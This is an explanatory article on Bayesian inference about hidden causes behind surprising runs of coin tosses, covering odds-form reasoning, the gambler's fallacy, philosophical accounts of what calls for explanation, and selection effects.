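# Inferring Hidden Conditions from a Surprising Run of Observations

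## Predicting the next toss and explaining the run

Inferring a hidden condition from a run of observations means reasoning backwards from the observed results to a hidden fact about the process that produced them. Doctors do this with test results, and factory inspectors with faulty parts. The standard teaching example is a coin. Older writers called this inverse probability, because the ordinary theory of chances starts from a known coin and works out which tosses to expect. Today it is the core of Bayesian statistics.

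Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and reports 19 heads and one tail. A fair coin gives exactly 19 heads about once in 52,000 sets of 20 tosses. We can ask what the next toss will be and what produced the run.

Even a person who only wants to win a bet on toss 21 needs some view of what caused the run. The coin may be weighted, the tosser may know how to make a coin land heads, or the coin may be ordinary and the reporter may have left out most of the tails. Any of these could easily lead to a report of 19 heads in 20 tosses, but they lead to different predictions if a stranger tosses the same coin in full view. Heads is still the good bet if the coin is weighted, but the chance is even if the run came from the tosser's skill or the reporting. Predicting a 95 percent chance of heads because 95 percent of the reported tosses were heads assumes that whatever produced the run will also affect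 the next toss, which is already a claim about the cause.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turned the connection into a rule. Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, tells the reader to find the probability of each possible cause given what has happened, multiply it by the probability of the future event if that cause is the real one, and add up the products. His example is an urn with two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. Either both balls are white, in which case two white draws were certain, or only one is, in which case they had a probability of 1/4. If the two cases were equally probable at the start, they now have probabilities 4/5 and 1/5. The probability of a third white draw is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10. An average of this kind is a *predictive probability*.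 (Laplace's rule of succession, which goes straight from a count of past successes to a prediction, is the same average taken over every possible bias.)

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

A *hidden condition* is a fact about the process that affects what people observe but that nobody observes directly, such as extra weight on one side of a coin or a dishonest reporter. A *hypothesis* describes the hidden conditions precisely enough to assign a probability to every possible observation. "This coin has two heads" and "each toss has a 3 in 4 chance of heads" are both hypotheses, but "there is something odd about this coin" is too vague to be one.

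The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is its probability before the reasoner takes the observations into account, and the *posterior probability* is its probability afterwards. The physicist E. T. Jaynes warned against taking these terms to refer to order in time. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), he treats prior information as whatever the reasoner knows beyond the data in hand, so a fact about the tosser learned after the last toss can still be prior information.

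The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the actual observations if the hypothesis is true. If a coin is fair, the probability of five heads in a row is 1/32. This is easy to confuse with the probability that the coin is fair given those five heads, which is usually not 1/32.

Getting from the likelihood to the posterior takes Bayes' theorem. Write P(H) for the probability of hypothesis H, and P(D | H) for the probability of the data D given H. There are two ways to write the probability that H and D are both true: P(H) × P(D | H), and P(D) × P(H | D). Setting them equal and dividing by P(D) gives

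P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D).

The awkward term is P(D), the probability of the data averaged over everything that might have produced them. It drops out if one writes the same equation for a rival hypothesis and divides one equation by the other. What remains is a relation between *odds*, where the odds between two hypotheses are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other:

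**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The *likelihood ratio* is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under its rival.

Suppose, for illustration, that one coin in 1,000 has two heads and the rest are fair. The prior odds on a two-headed coin are 1 to 999. Someone tosses a coin five times and gets five heads. A two-headed coin was certain to do that and a fair coin had a 1 in 32 chance, so the likelihood ratio is 32. The posterior odds are 32 to 999, or about 1 to 31, which is a probability of 3 percent. The coin is still almost certainly fair, and the predictive probability of heads on the sixth toss is only 51.6 percent. After ten heads, the likelihood ratio is 1,024, the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and the chance of another head is 75 percent.

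A two-headed coin cannot land tails, so the one tail in the running example's 20 tosses rules it out, unless somebody misread or misreported that toss. The full calculation for 19 heads in 20 tosses needs hypotheses that allow an occasional tail.

The prior matters a great deal when the run is short. Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, worked out some cases in an appendix to Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*. He supposed that a person knows nothing about an event beforehand, so every chance of its happening is equally believable. If the event then happens five times in a row, Price's formula gives odds of 63 to 1 that its chance is better than even. After the same five heads, the odds were 31 to 1 against the coin being two-headed. Both calculations are correct. Price noted that his results assume total ignorance, but everyone knows something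 about coins before the first toss.

Price had found the essay among the papers of his late friend Thomas Bayes and presented it to the Royal Society in London on 23 December 1763. Stigler (2013) writes in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* that almost everyone ignored it for the next half-century. Laplace did more to spread the method with a memoir in 1774. In *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, Stigler (1986) calls it the first widely read presentation of inverse probability.

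### Decibels of evidence

A long run requires multiplying many likelihood ratios. Adding is easier, so Jaynes measures evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by ten adds 10 decibels, and doubling them adds almost exactly 3.

| Evidence (decibels) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 |
| −10 | 1 to 10 | 0.09 |
| 0 | even | 0.5 |
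| 3 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 40 | 10,000 to 1 | 0.9999 |

On this scale, the odds that the coin is two-headed are easy to work out mentally. They start at −30 decibels and each head adds 3, so five heads bring them to −15 and ten bring them to zero. The scale also helps near certainty, where most people have no feeling for the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 but can see that 40 decibels is a good deal more than 30.

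Alan Turing used the same unit for codebreaking in the Second World War. He called it the deciban, after the town of Banbury, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper published only after it was declassified. He illustrates it with made-up statistics about a man who may have died of heart failure. One death in five is from heart failure, so that theory starts at −6 decibans. The man died in bed, which is more common with heart failure and adds 4.3. His father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

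A run can also contain evidence both for and against a hypothesis. Jaynes imagines eleven machines that make widgets. Ten produce one defective widget in six, and the eleventh produces one in three. An inspector picks an unlabelled box and wants to know if it came from the eleventh machine. The prior odds are 1 to 10, or −10 decibels. Each bad widget adds 3 decibels and each good one subtracts about 1. If five of twelve widgets are bad, the total is −10 + 15 − 7 = −2 decibels, a probability of roughly 0.4, so the inspector should keep testing.

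Adding evidence this way works under two conditions. First, it must compare one hypothesis with a single rival. With three or more hypotheses, the odds of one against all the others together do not move by a fixed amount per observation, because the mix of the others changes as some become less believable. Second, the pieces of evidence must be independent of each other if the hypothesis is true, and also if the rival is true.

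### Independence when the bias is unknown

Two events are independent, by Bayes's definition, when one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. Coin tosses are the usual example, but they are independent only for somebody who knows the coin's *bias*, the long-run share of heads that this coin and this way of tossing would produce. For somebody who doesn't know the bias, past tosses can help predict future ones, though people who have learned that tosses are independent sometimes conclude otherwise.

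Laplace shows why with a coin that slightly favours one face, though nobody knows which. The chance of heads is either 11/20 or 9/20, and the two are equally probable, so the first toss is equally likely to land heads or tails. The probability of two heads in a row is 121/400 if the coin favours heads and 81/400 if it favours tails, which averages to 101/400. For a coin known to be fair, it would be 100/400. Getting heads on the first toss therefore raises the chance of heads on the second from 50 percent to 50.5 percent.

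The route goes through the hidden condition. After one head, the probability that the coin favours heads is no longer 1/2 but 11/20, and the prediction for the next toss shifts with it: 11/20 × 11/20 + 9/20 × 9/20 = 0.505. In general, if tosses are independent given the bias b, then

P(two heads) = average of b² = (average of b)² + variance of b,

where the variance measures how spread out the reasoner's beliefs about b are. In Laplace's case it is (1/20)², which is exactly the extra 1/400. A variance is never negative. So under these assumptions a head can never make the next head less probable, and it makes it more probable whenever there is any doubt about the bias.

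Earlier tosses can inform a prediction about the next one without physically affecting it. Jaynes distinguishes causal independence from what he calls logical independence. The apple crop doesn't affect the peach crop, but someone who hears that the apples did well will expect more peaches because both depend on the same weather. Similarly, tosses of a coin with unknown bias all depend on that bias, which the reasoner is still learning about. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the next toss from the earlier ones.

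A past run also stops helping us predict the next toss if the tosses no longer share a cause. Laplace remarks that if we change the coin at every throw, past throws can't help us predict future ones. That is right if any common cause would be in the coin. But if the tosser has learned to control how the coin lands, changing it each time makes little difference.

### The gambler's fallacy

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a tail is due after a run of heads. Laplace saw it in the French lottery, where crowds bet on numbers that had not come up for a long time. He attributed it to gamblers judging the next outcome as if the sequence had not yet started. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, and after nine heads the gambler still has that small number in mind. But nine of the ten heads have already happened. Nine heads followed by a tail had the same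 1 in 1,024 chance at the outset, so if the coin is fair, the tenth toss is an even bet.

Textbooks often correct the gambler only by saying that "the coin has no memory". Laplace went further. Nine heads suggest that the coin leans towards heads, so heads is a better bet on the tenth toss than tails, which the gambler expects.

Some processes do make the opposite result more likely after a run. If you draw balls from an urn with a limited number of white and black ones and don't put them back, each white ball makes black more probable on the next draw. Someone who bets on tails after nine heads is treating the coin like that urn. This is a legitimate hypothesis about a hidden condition, but it has to be tested against the data like any other. Suppose that some device cuts the chance of heads to 40 percent after every head. In a run of ten heads, each head after the first multiplies the odds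 on this device against a fair coin by 0.4/0.5, which lowers them by 8.7 decibels in total. A longer run is stronger evidence against the self-correcting coin, so the gambler becomes more confident in tails as the hypothesis that would justify that confidence becomes less probable.

Someone who is *certain* that the coin is fair may be making a different mistake. They give the fair coin a prior probability of exactly 1 and every alternative 0, and multiplying 0 by any likelihood ratio still gives 0. Their forecast therefore stays at 50 percent after 19 heads in 20 tosses, and would stay there after a thousand heads. Someone who is only nearly certain can still change their mind. If they give a two-headed coin a prior probability of one in a million, it starts at −60 decibels, and 20 straight heads make it about as probable as the fair coin. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026),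 which also uses a coin with two possible biases, concludes more generally that the information in an observation depends on the observer.

Strong confidence in fairness is sometimes reasonable. Laplace thought it just as foolish to bet on the lottery numbers that had come up most often, because the organisers mixed the numbers so thoroughly. Still, he calculated whether chance alone could explain how often several of these numbers had come up, and found that it could. Someone whose prior probability of fairness was exactly 1 would have had no reason to do this calculation.

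### The order of the inference

Most of the work in a real case lies outside the multiplication. The steps go in this order:

1. Judge whether the run calls for an explanation at all, since a fair coin gives every particular sequence of 20 tosses the same tiny probability.
2. Find out how the observations arrived, and whether some results were more likely than others to get through.
3. List the hidden conditions that could have produced the run, and give each a prior probability.
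4. Work out what each of them implies for the tosses already seen and for the next one.
5. Compute the posterior probabilities.
6. Ask how much further tosses could change them, and which explanations no number of tosses would separate.
7. Check whether even the best hypothesis on the list fits the data badly, in which case the true one is probably missing.

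## Judging whether a pattern calls for an explanation

Six tosses of a fair coin can come out in 64 equally likely ways, so HHHHHH and HTHHTT each have a probability of 1/64. Yet most people wonder about the coin after seeing HHHHHH but not after seeing HTHHTT.

Improbability alone doesn't make a result suspicious. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so someone who suspected a coin whenever it gave an improbable result would suspect every coin after 20 tosses. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) gives an example from the New York State Lottery. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, the three-digit draw came up 9-1-1, and the lottery authorities started an internal investigation. A draw of 7-2-3 would have worried nobody, although both numbers had a 1 in 1,000 chance.

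### Rival explanations

Laplace gave part of the answer in a passage that Griffiths quotes. He imagines finding letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". This arrangement is no less likely to occur by chance than any other, but because the word is in use, it is far more probable that a person put the letters in that order. If no language had the word, we would not suspect that anyone had arranged them.

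The philosopher Paul Horwich used a similar idea to define a surprising event in his 1982 book *Probability and Evidence*. Such an event is improbable under the circumstances we had assumed, and it makes us doubt that assumption because some other view of the circumstances, implausible at first but not wildly so, would make the event highly probable. The philosopher Roger White adopted this definition and illustrated it with a monkey at a keyboard, in a passage quoted in *Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022), a post on the blog Conscience and Consciousness. If the monkey types "nie348n sio 9q", we go on assuming that it is hitting keys at random, but if it types "I want a banana", we start to think that somebody trained it or tampered with the keyboard.

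White wanted to use the account to address why the universe permits life. Physicists have found that life could not have existed if certain constants and initial conditions of the universe had been slightly different. White argues that this needs an explanation and that God would provide one, while Derek Parfit used the same starting point to argue that there are many universes.

Baras (2018), in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation*, points out that Horwich's definition treats two ideas as one. The first is that the event casts doubt on what we believed about the circumstances. The second is that some rival hypothesis makes the event highly probable. The first can be true without the second. Suppose a coin lands heads 19 times in 20 tosses, with the only tail on the seventh. A coin with a 95 percent chance of heads would produce that exact sequence only about 2 percent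 of the time, so even a very good rival hypothesis doesn't make it highly probable. But a fair coin would produce it only about one time in a million. Our belief that the coin is fair should be shaken because the sequence is nearly 20,000 times more likely under the rival hypothesis.

Deciding which rival hypotheses to allow is harder. Baras imagines a die that lands 3535353535. The hypothesis that a magician controls the die and likes that sequence would explain it perfectly. But a magician who likes 1642346124 would explain that sequence just as well, so if we allow such hypotheses, we would need an explanation for every sequence of rolls.

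Horwich's answer is to count only rivals whose prior probability isn't negligible. To see why this works, suppose there is some small chance that a magician controls a die, and we have no idea which sequence of ten rolls the magician likes. Ten rolls can come out in about 60 million ways, so we must divide that small chance among 60 million possible favourites. When the die lands 1642346124, the hypothesis that the magician likes that sequence gains a likelihood ratio of 60 million, which exactly cancels the division. The probability that a magician is at work therefore ends up where it started. Fitting the data doesn't count in favour of a hypothesis that somebody invents afterwards to fit them.

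The cancellation fails for 3535353535 because we don't think all sequences are equally likely to be a magician's favourite. People who control dice tend to produce repeated numbers, alternations and other patterns that an audience will notice.

### Surprise, expectations and types

Harker, and Schlesinger before him, objected that Horwich's definition misses some surprises. Suppose we examine a die so thoroughly that we are certain it is fair, and it then lands on a five ten times in a row. On Horwich's account the result shouldn't surprise us, because no rival explanation is left, but we would surely be amazed.

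Baras replies that being amazed is different from having a reason to believe in a hidden cause. If we are certain that the die is fair, we should conclude that the ten fives were luck, even if they amaze us. Conversely, once a coin has landed heads a thousand times, another head surprises nobody, but the run still needs an explanation. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising*, treat surprise as an emotion that fits facts which are both unexpected and significant to the person. Winning the lottery, for example, warrants surprise but is not evidence that the draw was rigged.

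We can also be curious about facts that could not have been otherwise. Baras, in *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation*, borrows an example about the digits on a calculator. If you type any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 951159, the result is always divisible by 37. This seems to call for an explanation, and it has one. The three digits are always evenly spaced, and every number built this way from evenly spaced digits is a multiple of 1,221, which is 33 × 37. But the fact is necessary, so its probability was always 1. Baras concludes that a fact can call for explanation without being improbable. With a run of coin tosses, though, we want to know whether the run should change our beliefs about the process, and probability still matters for that.

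Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich (and Some Advocates of the Fine-Tuning Argument)*, offered a different definition. An event is surprising if our background beliefs make it highly improbable and it also goes against something we expected. We expect a fair die to give a jumbled sequence, so ten fives in a row are surprising and 1642346124 isn't. But it is hard to say what counts as an expectation. Before rolling the die, we could have been almost certain that it would not land 1642346124. If any near-certainty counts as an expectation, then every improbable sequence goes against one and is surprising by this definition.

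Schlesinger proposed that an event needs explaining if it belongs to an improbable *type*, an idea Baras develops in *Calling for Explanation: An Extraordinary Account*, an undated manuscript. Suppose someone rolls a die twenty times and gets 12345612345612345612. That sequence is no less probable than 21454523332651115654. But the first is orderly, and very few possible sequences are, so getting an orderly one is improbable. The second belongs to the enormous class of messy sequences. We judge the type's probability from what we knew about the die and how it was rolled, leaving out the results. Otherwise, if a die had alternated between 3 and 4 for hundreds of rolls, the pattern would no longer need explaining, because by then we would expect it to continue.

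Schlesinger's account has much the same problem as Harker's. Any sequence belongs to some improbable type, even if that type is just "sequences identical to this one". In the manuscript, Baras answers that we sort things into types all the time without a theory of how to do it. An insurer estimating the chance that a healthy, middle-class man of 51 will live another 11 years must choose which past customers to compare him with. No rule settles the choice, yet insurers make useful estimates. Baras adds that the two accounts are nearly equivalent if we have expectations only about types.

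That is a reasonable defence of using types, but it leaves open which types are relevant to whether a coin is fair. Griffiths gives an example where one obvious choice, sorting sequences by their number of heads, goes wrong. The chance of four heads in four tosses is 6.25 percent, and the chance of exactly 15 heads in 23 tosses is 5.8 percent. By this standard 15 heads in 23 is the more suspicious result, but almost nobody would agree. There are only five possible head counts for four tosses but 24 for 23 tosses, so each count in the longer run tends to be less probable. We need to ask how probable the result would be if the coin were unfair, and we can't work that out from the type alone.

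### Simple patterns

Perhaps the results that need explaining are the orderly ones. The philosopher Thomas Nagel took this view of regularities and patterns in nature. Computer science offers a measure of order called *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence. A hundred alternating coin tosses have a short program, such as "print HT 50 times". For most sequences, no program is much shorter than one that lists every toss.

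Simple patterns are evidence against a fair coin because there are few short programs. If we write each toss as one bit, a 0 or a 1, fewer than one sequence in 500 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the sequence itself, so a fair coin will rarely produce a sequence that we can compress by that much. Now suppose that the alternative to the fair coin is a process that follows some simple rule, and that each extra bit in a rule halves that rule's probability. A run of *n* tosses that follows a rule of *k* bits then has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ under the alternative, and 1/2ⁿ under the fair coin. The likelihood ratio is at least 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so each bit by which the rule is shorter than the run adds 3 decibels of evidence for the alternative. If the rule for the hundred alternating tosses takes 20 bits, the 80-bit difference gives 240 decibels.

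The weak point is the assumption that the rival explanation, a hidden cause, would tend to produce simple results. Simplicity is evidence for a hidden cause only if this is true, as it usually is for coins and dice. Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, observes that natural constraints often produce simple patterns, while people who interfere with a process tend to produce results that mean something to people.

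Whether a sequence looks simple also depends on what the observer knows. Suppose twelve rolls of a ten-sided die give 314159265359. The sequence looks messy to anyone who doesn't recognise it as pi rounded to twelve figures. In a run of only six coin tosses, the choice of programming language can easily matter more than any saving in length. HHHHHH makes us suspicious mainly because we know that coins can have two heads and that people can cheat.

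Disorder can need explaining too. Baras describes a stone that is thrown into the air and then darts up, down, left and right. Stones normally follow a smooth curve, so this irregular path is improbable under ordinary circumstances. Order is a sign of a hidden cause when the process we had assumed, such as tossing a fair coin, would produce disorder.

### Coincidences and discoveries

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, put the comparison into a formula. The strength of a coincidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

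log [ P(result | a process with some regularity) / P(result | a random process) ]

To use it, one has to say what the regular process might be. Suppose that it is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally probable. For a particular sequence of *n* tosses with *h* heads, averaging over the possible biases gives

**likelihood ratio = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, h)]**

where C(n, h) is the number of different orders in which *h* heads can occur among *n* tosses.

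There is one way to get six heads in six tosses, so the ratio for HHHHHH is 64/7, or about 9 to 1 in favour of an unknown bias. There are 20 ways to get three heads in six, so the ratio for HTHHTT is 64/140, or about 2 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. The two sequences are equally probable if the coin is fair, but HHHHHH is 20 times as probable as HTHHTT if its bias is unknown.

By the same formula, the four heads in four tosses favour an unknown bias over a fair coin by 3.2 to 1, while 15 heads in 23 tosses slightly favour the fair coin. But HTHTHT and HTHHTT get the same score because both have three heads. The formula can detect alternation only if the regular processes include one that alternates.

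Even when the likelihood ratio is high, we need the prior odds to judge whether a pattern calls for an explanation. Griffiths defines a coincidence as an event that supports a hypothesis, but not strongly enough to make us accept it. The likelihood ratio favours the surprising hypothesis, but the prior odds are so low that the posterior odds are still against it or close to even. If the likelihood ratio is large enough to overcome the prior odds, we have evidence for a discovery.

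Griffiths compares two experiments. In one, a laboratory injects pregnant rats with a drug that may affect the sex of their young, and the first eight born are all male. In the other, a friend claims psychic control over coins, and the first eight tosses are all heads. The likelihood ratio favoring a real effect over chance is 256/9, or about 28, in both cases. If the drug had a 1 in 5 chance of working before the experiment, the odds are now 7 to 1 that it works. If the friend's powers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, the odds are still about 350 to 1 against them, and we would call the eight heads a coincidence. Sixteen heads would bring the odds to about 2.6 to 1 against. Griffiths calls results in this middle region *suspicious coincidences*, and he found in an experiment that people set different thresholds for rats and psychics when judging whether a result is a coincidence.

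The 19 heads in 20 tosses can also be any of these. The formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 2,500, or 34 decibels, in favour of an unknown bias.

| Prior probability that the process is biased | Odds after 19 heads in 20 tosses | Probability of bias | What the run is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 to 1 against | 0.2% | A coincidence |
| 1 in 2,500 | About even | 50% | A suspicious coincidence |
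| 1 in 100 | 25 to 1 in favour | 96% | Evidence of a hidden condition |

On this definition, a coincidence can become a discovery. In 1695 the astronomer Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken very similar paths and had come about 76 years apart. Three separate comets could have done that by chance. Halley inferred that they were a single comet and predicted that it would return around 1758, and it was seen again in December of that year.

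Philosophers often use the word "coincidence" differently. In *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, Bhogal holds that whether a striking match is a coincidence depends on how it came about, whatever anybody believed at the time. The eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. Bhogal says this wasn't a coincidence, because evolution favours an excess of male births to make up for higher mortality among male infants. On Griffiths's definition, the same run could have been a coincidence to somebody who thought such a cause almost impossible.

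### Whether strikingness is evidence in itself

Many philosophers go further than Horwich and treat the strikingness of a fact as a reason in its own right. Baras calls this the *striking principle*. It holds that some facts are striking, and that if a theory implies that a striking fact has no explanation, we have a reason to reject the theory or doubt the fact. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for a hundred tosses. According to the principle, we have a reason to reject the hypothesis that this happened by chance, even before we have thought of anything that might make a coin alternate.

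Baras first argues that ordinary probability already accounts for the examples supporters use to defend the principle. These include a monkey that types a sentence about Curious George, pebbles on an Alaskan shore that lie in rings, and two people who keep turning up in the same cafés and museums all year. Baras agrees that none of these is likely to be chance. But a trained monkey, a natural process that sorts pebbles and a love affair each have some prior probability, and each makes the observations much more probable than chance does. We already have good reasons to accept the rules of probability, so if they account for every example, the examples give us no reason to add another principle.

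The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the exact condition. We should think the coin is probably not an ordinary one when

P(run | not ordinary) / P(run | ordinary) > P(ordinary) / P(not ordinary).

Nothing in it measures how striking the run is.

The best reply is that we often reject chance without having another explanation in mind. Nobody knows of a mechanism that would make a coin alternate between heads and tails, so it is unclear where the probability on the left-hand side would come from. Baras himself conceded in 2018 that Bayesian reasoning is a poor model of someone who has no plausible alternative yet but has good reason to expect one. Perhaps strikingness justifies that expectation.

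In the 2019 paper, Baras answers that a vague rival hypothesis is enough. We can give some probability to the idea that *something* is controlling the tosses, and we know from experience that such things tend to produce simple patterns. As a rough example, suppose that the chance of any hidden mechanism is one in a million, and that such a mechanism would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing strict alternation, equally likely to start with heads or tails. The mechanism then contributes 5 in 10 billion to the probability of an alternating run that starts with heads. Over 20 tosses, a fair coin contributes about one in a million, so it is still the better explanation by roughly 1,900 to 1. Over 31 tosses, the two are about level. Over 100 tosses, the mechanism is ahead by a factor of more than 10²⁰, and it would still be far ahead if the guess of 1 in 1,000 were too high by a factor of a million.

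So the reply has some force for short runs, where the answer depends on a guess about what unknown mechanisms do, and "that's striking" may be the only way a person can express that guess. But the guess is still about a likelihood. Once someone has stated it, along with the priors, treating the run's strikingness as further evidence would count the same thing twice. The feeling that a run is odd is still useful, because it can make us look for rival explanations we hadn't considered.

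An independent principle would matter more where we have no experience to guess from. We have seen many coins, but nobody has watched many universes form and learned which kinds are common. Baras, drawing on David Hume, argues that this is a problem for anyone who reasons from coins to the origin of the universe. If strikingness only summarizes familiar likelihoods, calling the universe striking doesn't supply the likelihoods we lack. In *Calling for Explanation* (2022), Baras also argues that "calling for explanation" is a figure of speech with no fixed meaning, and that everybody should forget about it.

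### A working test

Judging a suspicious run requires naming a rival explanation and estimating its likelihood ratio against chance. Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets HHTHHTHHTHHT. The rival explanation is that something makes the coin repeat a short pattern.

We chose the pattern "repeats HHT" after seeing the tosses, and a repeating TTH or HTH would have impressed us as much. The rival hypothesis should therefore cover all ten sequences of twelve tosses that repeat a block of three or fewer. If it is equally likely to produce any of them, it gives the actual run a probability of 1/10, and the likelihood ratio is about 410, or 26 decibels. Taking "repeats HHT" alone as the rival would overstate the ratio as 2¹², or 4,096.

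We can also use this number to work out how probable the rival must have been beforehand for the run to make it credible. Somebody who had given a repeating mechanism a 1 in 410 chance should now think it about as likely as not, provided that nobody picked this run out of hundreds of others because it looked odd. With a prior of one in a million, coincidence is still the better explanation for now. If the pattern continues, each new toss adds 3 decibels of evidence, and after another twelve the mechanism will be more probable than coincidence even from that prior.

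## Checking how the observations reached you

If you didn't see the tosses yourself, what you have observed is a report of them. The likelihood of a hypothesis is then the probability that you would receive this report if the hypothesis were true, given how people gathered the results and passed them on. To find it, take each set of tosses that could have led to the report, multiply its probability under the hypothesis by the probability that it would lead to this report, and add up the products:

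P(report | H) = sum of P(tosses | H) × P(report | tosses, H)

If a witness decides beforehand to watch 20 tosses and then correctly reports them all, the second factor is 1 and you can use the ordinary likelihood. You can't if some results were more likely than others to reach you, because that causes a distortion called a *selection effect*.

Suppose a reporter tosses a fair coin and leaves out 19 of every 20 tails. From 2,000 tosses you would hear of about 1,000 heads and 50 tails, which is almost exactly what an honest reporter would tell you about a coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time. A longer list won't help you tell the two apart, so you need to find out whether the reporter leaves out results.

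### Ten heads on television

A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of giving ten heads in ten tosses, and a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Ten heads in a row therefore favour the 90 percent coin by about 357 to 1.

Now suppose the tosser made 2,000 tosses and showed you only a run of ten heads. The 90 percent coin was almost certain to produce such a run somewhere. With a fair coin, any given toss has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being a tail followed by ten heads. There are nearly 2,000 places where this could happen, so we should expect about 0.97 such runs, and the chance of getting at least one is about 62 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 357 to 1/0.62, or about 1.6.

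In *The System*, which the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed on 1 February 2008, viewers saw the illusionist Derren Brown toss a coin ten times and get ten heads. According to Shakeshaft's *Derren Brown*, a website that summarises his programmes, he explained later in the broadcast that this had taken over nine hours of filming. NRICH's classroom exercise *The Derren Brown Coin Flipping Scam* puts the time at about ten hours and notes that he showed only the last ten tosses.

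Brown planned to keep tossing until he got ten heads in a row. Anyone who does this will eventually succeed with any coin that can land heads, so the likelihood ratio between the two coins is 1 for a viewer who saw only those ten tosses.

The filming time is much better evidence. A fair coin takes 2,046 tosses on average to produce ten heads in a row, while a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time takes about 19. At NRICH's guess of one toss every five seconds, ten hours of filming is 7,200 tosses. Only about 3 percent of people with a fair coin would need more than that, so Brown was unlucky, but needing that many with the biased coin would be close to impossible.

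### Many chances for a coincidence

This can also happen without anyone editing a film. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller used the name "law of truly large numbers" for the principle that almost any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough sample. Dartmouth College's CHANCE course uses it to challenge the enormous odds that news reports quote for coincidences. If something has a one in a million chance of happening to a given person on a given day, it will happen to about 60 people a day in a country of 60 million. A reporter who finds one of those people will probably quote the odds as one in a million.

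We also have to count the kinds of coincidence that would have made the news. If there were a hundred kinds, each with the same one-in-a-million chance, the country's reporters would have about 6,000 cases a day to choose from.

The importance of how the observations reached you depends on the hypothesis. NRICH asks what would happen if everyone in Britain, about 61 million people, tossed a coin until they got ten heads in a row. About 60,000 of them would succeed with their first ten tosses. If a newspaper printed one of these people's stories, it would not be evidence that some people can control coins by thought, because the paper would have had such a story to print even if nobody could.

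But the ten heads are still evidence about this person's coin. Suppose one coin in a million is two-headed, so about 61 of the tossers have one. All 61 will get heads on their first ten tosses, as will about 1 in 1,000 of the other tossers, so the person in the newspaper has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a two-headed coin. That is about 1,000 times the chance before we read the story, the same increase as if we had picked the coin ourselves and watched it land heads ten times. The other tossers' results don't weaken this evidence because they come from different coins. In the example of 2,000 tosses, the same coin had all the extra chances to produce a run of heads.

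### The inverse gambler's fallacy

*The inverse gambler's fallacy* (Hacking, 1987) named the reverse mistake, which is to infer from a remarkable result that there must have been many tries. Someone walks into a casino, sees a player roll a double six, and concludes that the player has been rolling for a long time. But this roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six whether it was the player's first or thousandth.

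The inference would be good if a friend had promised to call the visitor in as soon as a double six came up. Brown's viewers could also correctly infer from the ten heads that he had been tossing for hours, because he was going to show ten heads whenever he got them.

Philosophers disagree about which of these cases resembles our position in the universe. Some, such as Parfit, take the fact that our universe permits life as a sign that there are many universes. Hacking objected to this inference for universes that follow one another in time, and Roger White extended the objection to every kind of multiverse. In White's view, other universes don't make it any more likely that *this* one would permit life.

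John Leslie and P. J. McGrath replied that Hacking had overlooked a selection effect, since nobody could have observed a universe without life. Goff describes McGrath's analogy in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* Jane sleeps while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once, and somebody wakes her only if one of them rolls a double six. When she wakes, she rightly infers that there were several players, because a single player would have had a 1 in 36 chance of waking her, while 36 players would have had a 64 percent chance.

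White answers by giving each sleeper a separate partner, who wakes only that sleeper. Jane's chance of waking is now 1 in 36 however many other pairs there are, so waking gives her no evidence about their number. In both versions she could not have observed a failure, but in McGrath's version any double six would have woken her. White thinks we are like Jane in the second version, because if another universe had permitted life instead of ours, other beings would have lived there and we would not have existed.

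Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, holds that the inference depends entirely on the procedure that selects the universe we observe. His model is an urn that is equally likely to contain one ball or two. Each ball is equally likely to be large or small, and only a small one fits through the hole. A small ball comes out half the time if there is one ball and three-quarters of the time if there are two, so seeing one favours two balls by 3 to 2. Klaas Landsman objects that we are more like someone who wants to know how many other urns there are but may draw from only one, which holds a single ball. Drawing a small ball doesn't help them find out. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, traces the disagreement to whether it is rational to reason as if we could have lived in a different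 universe.

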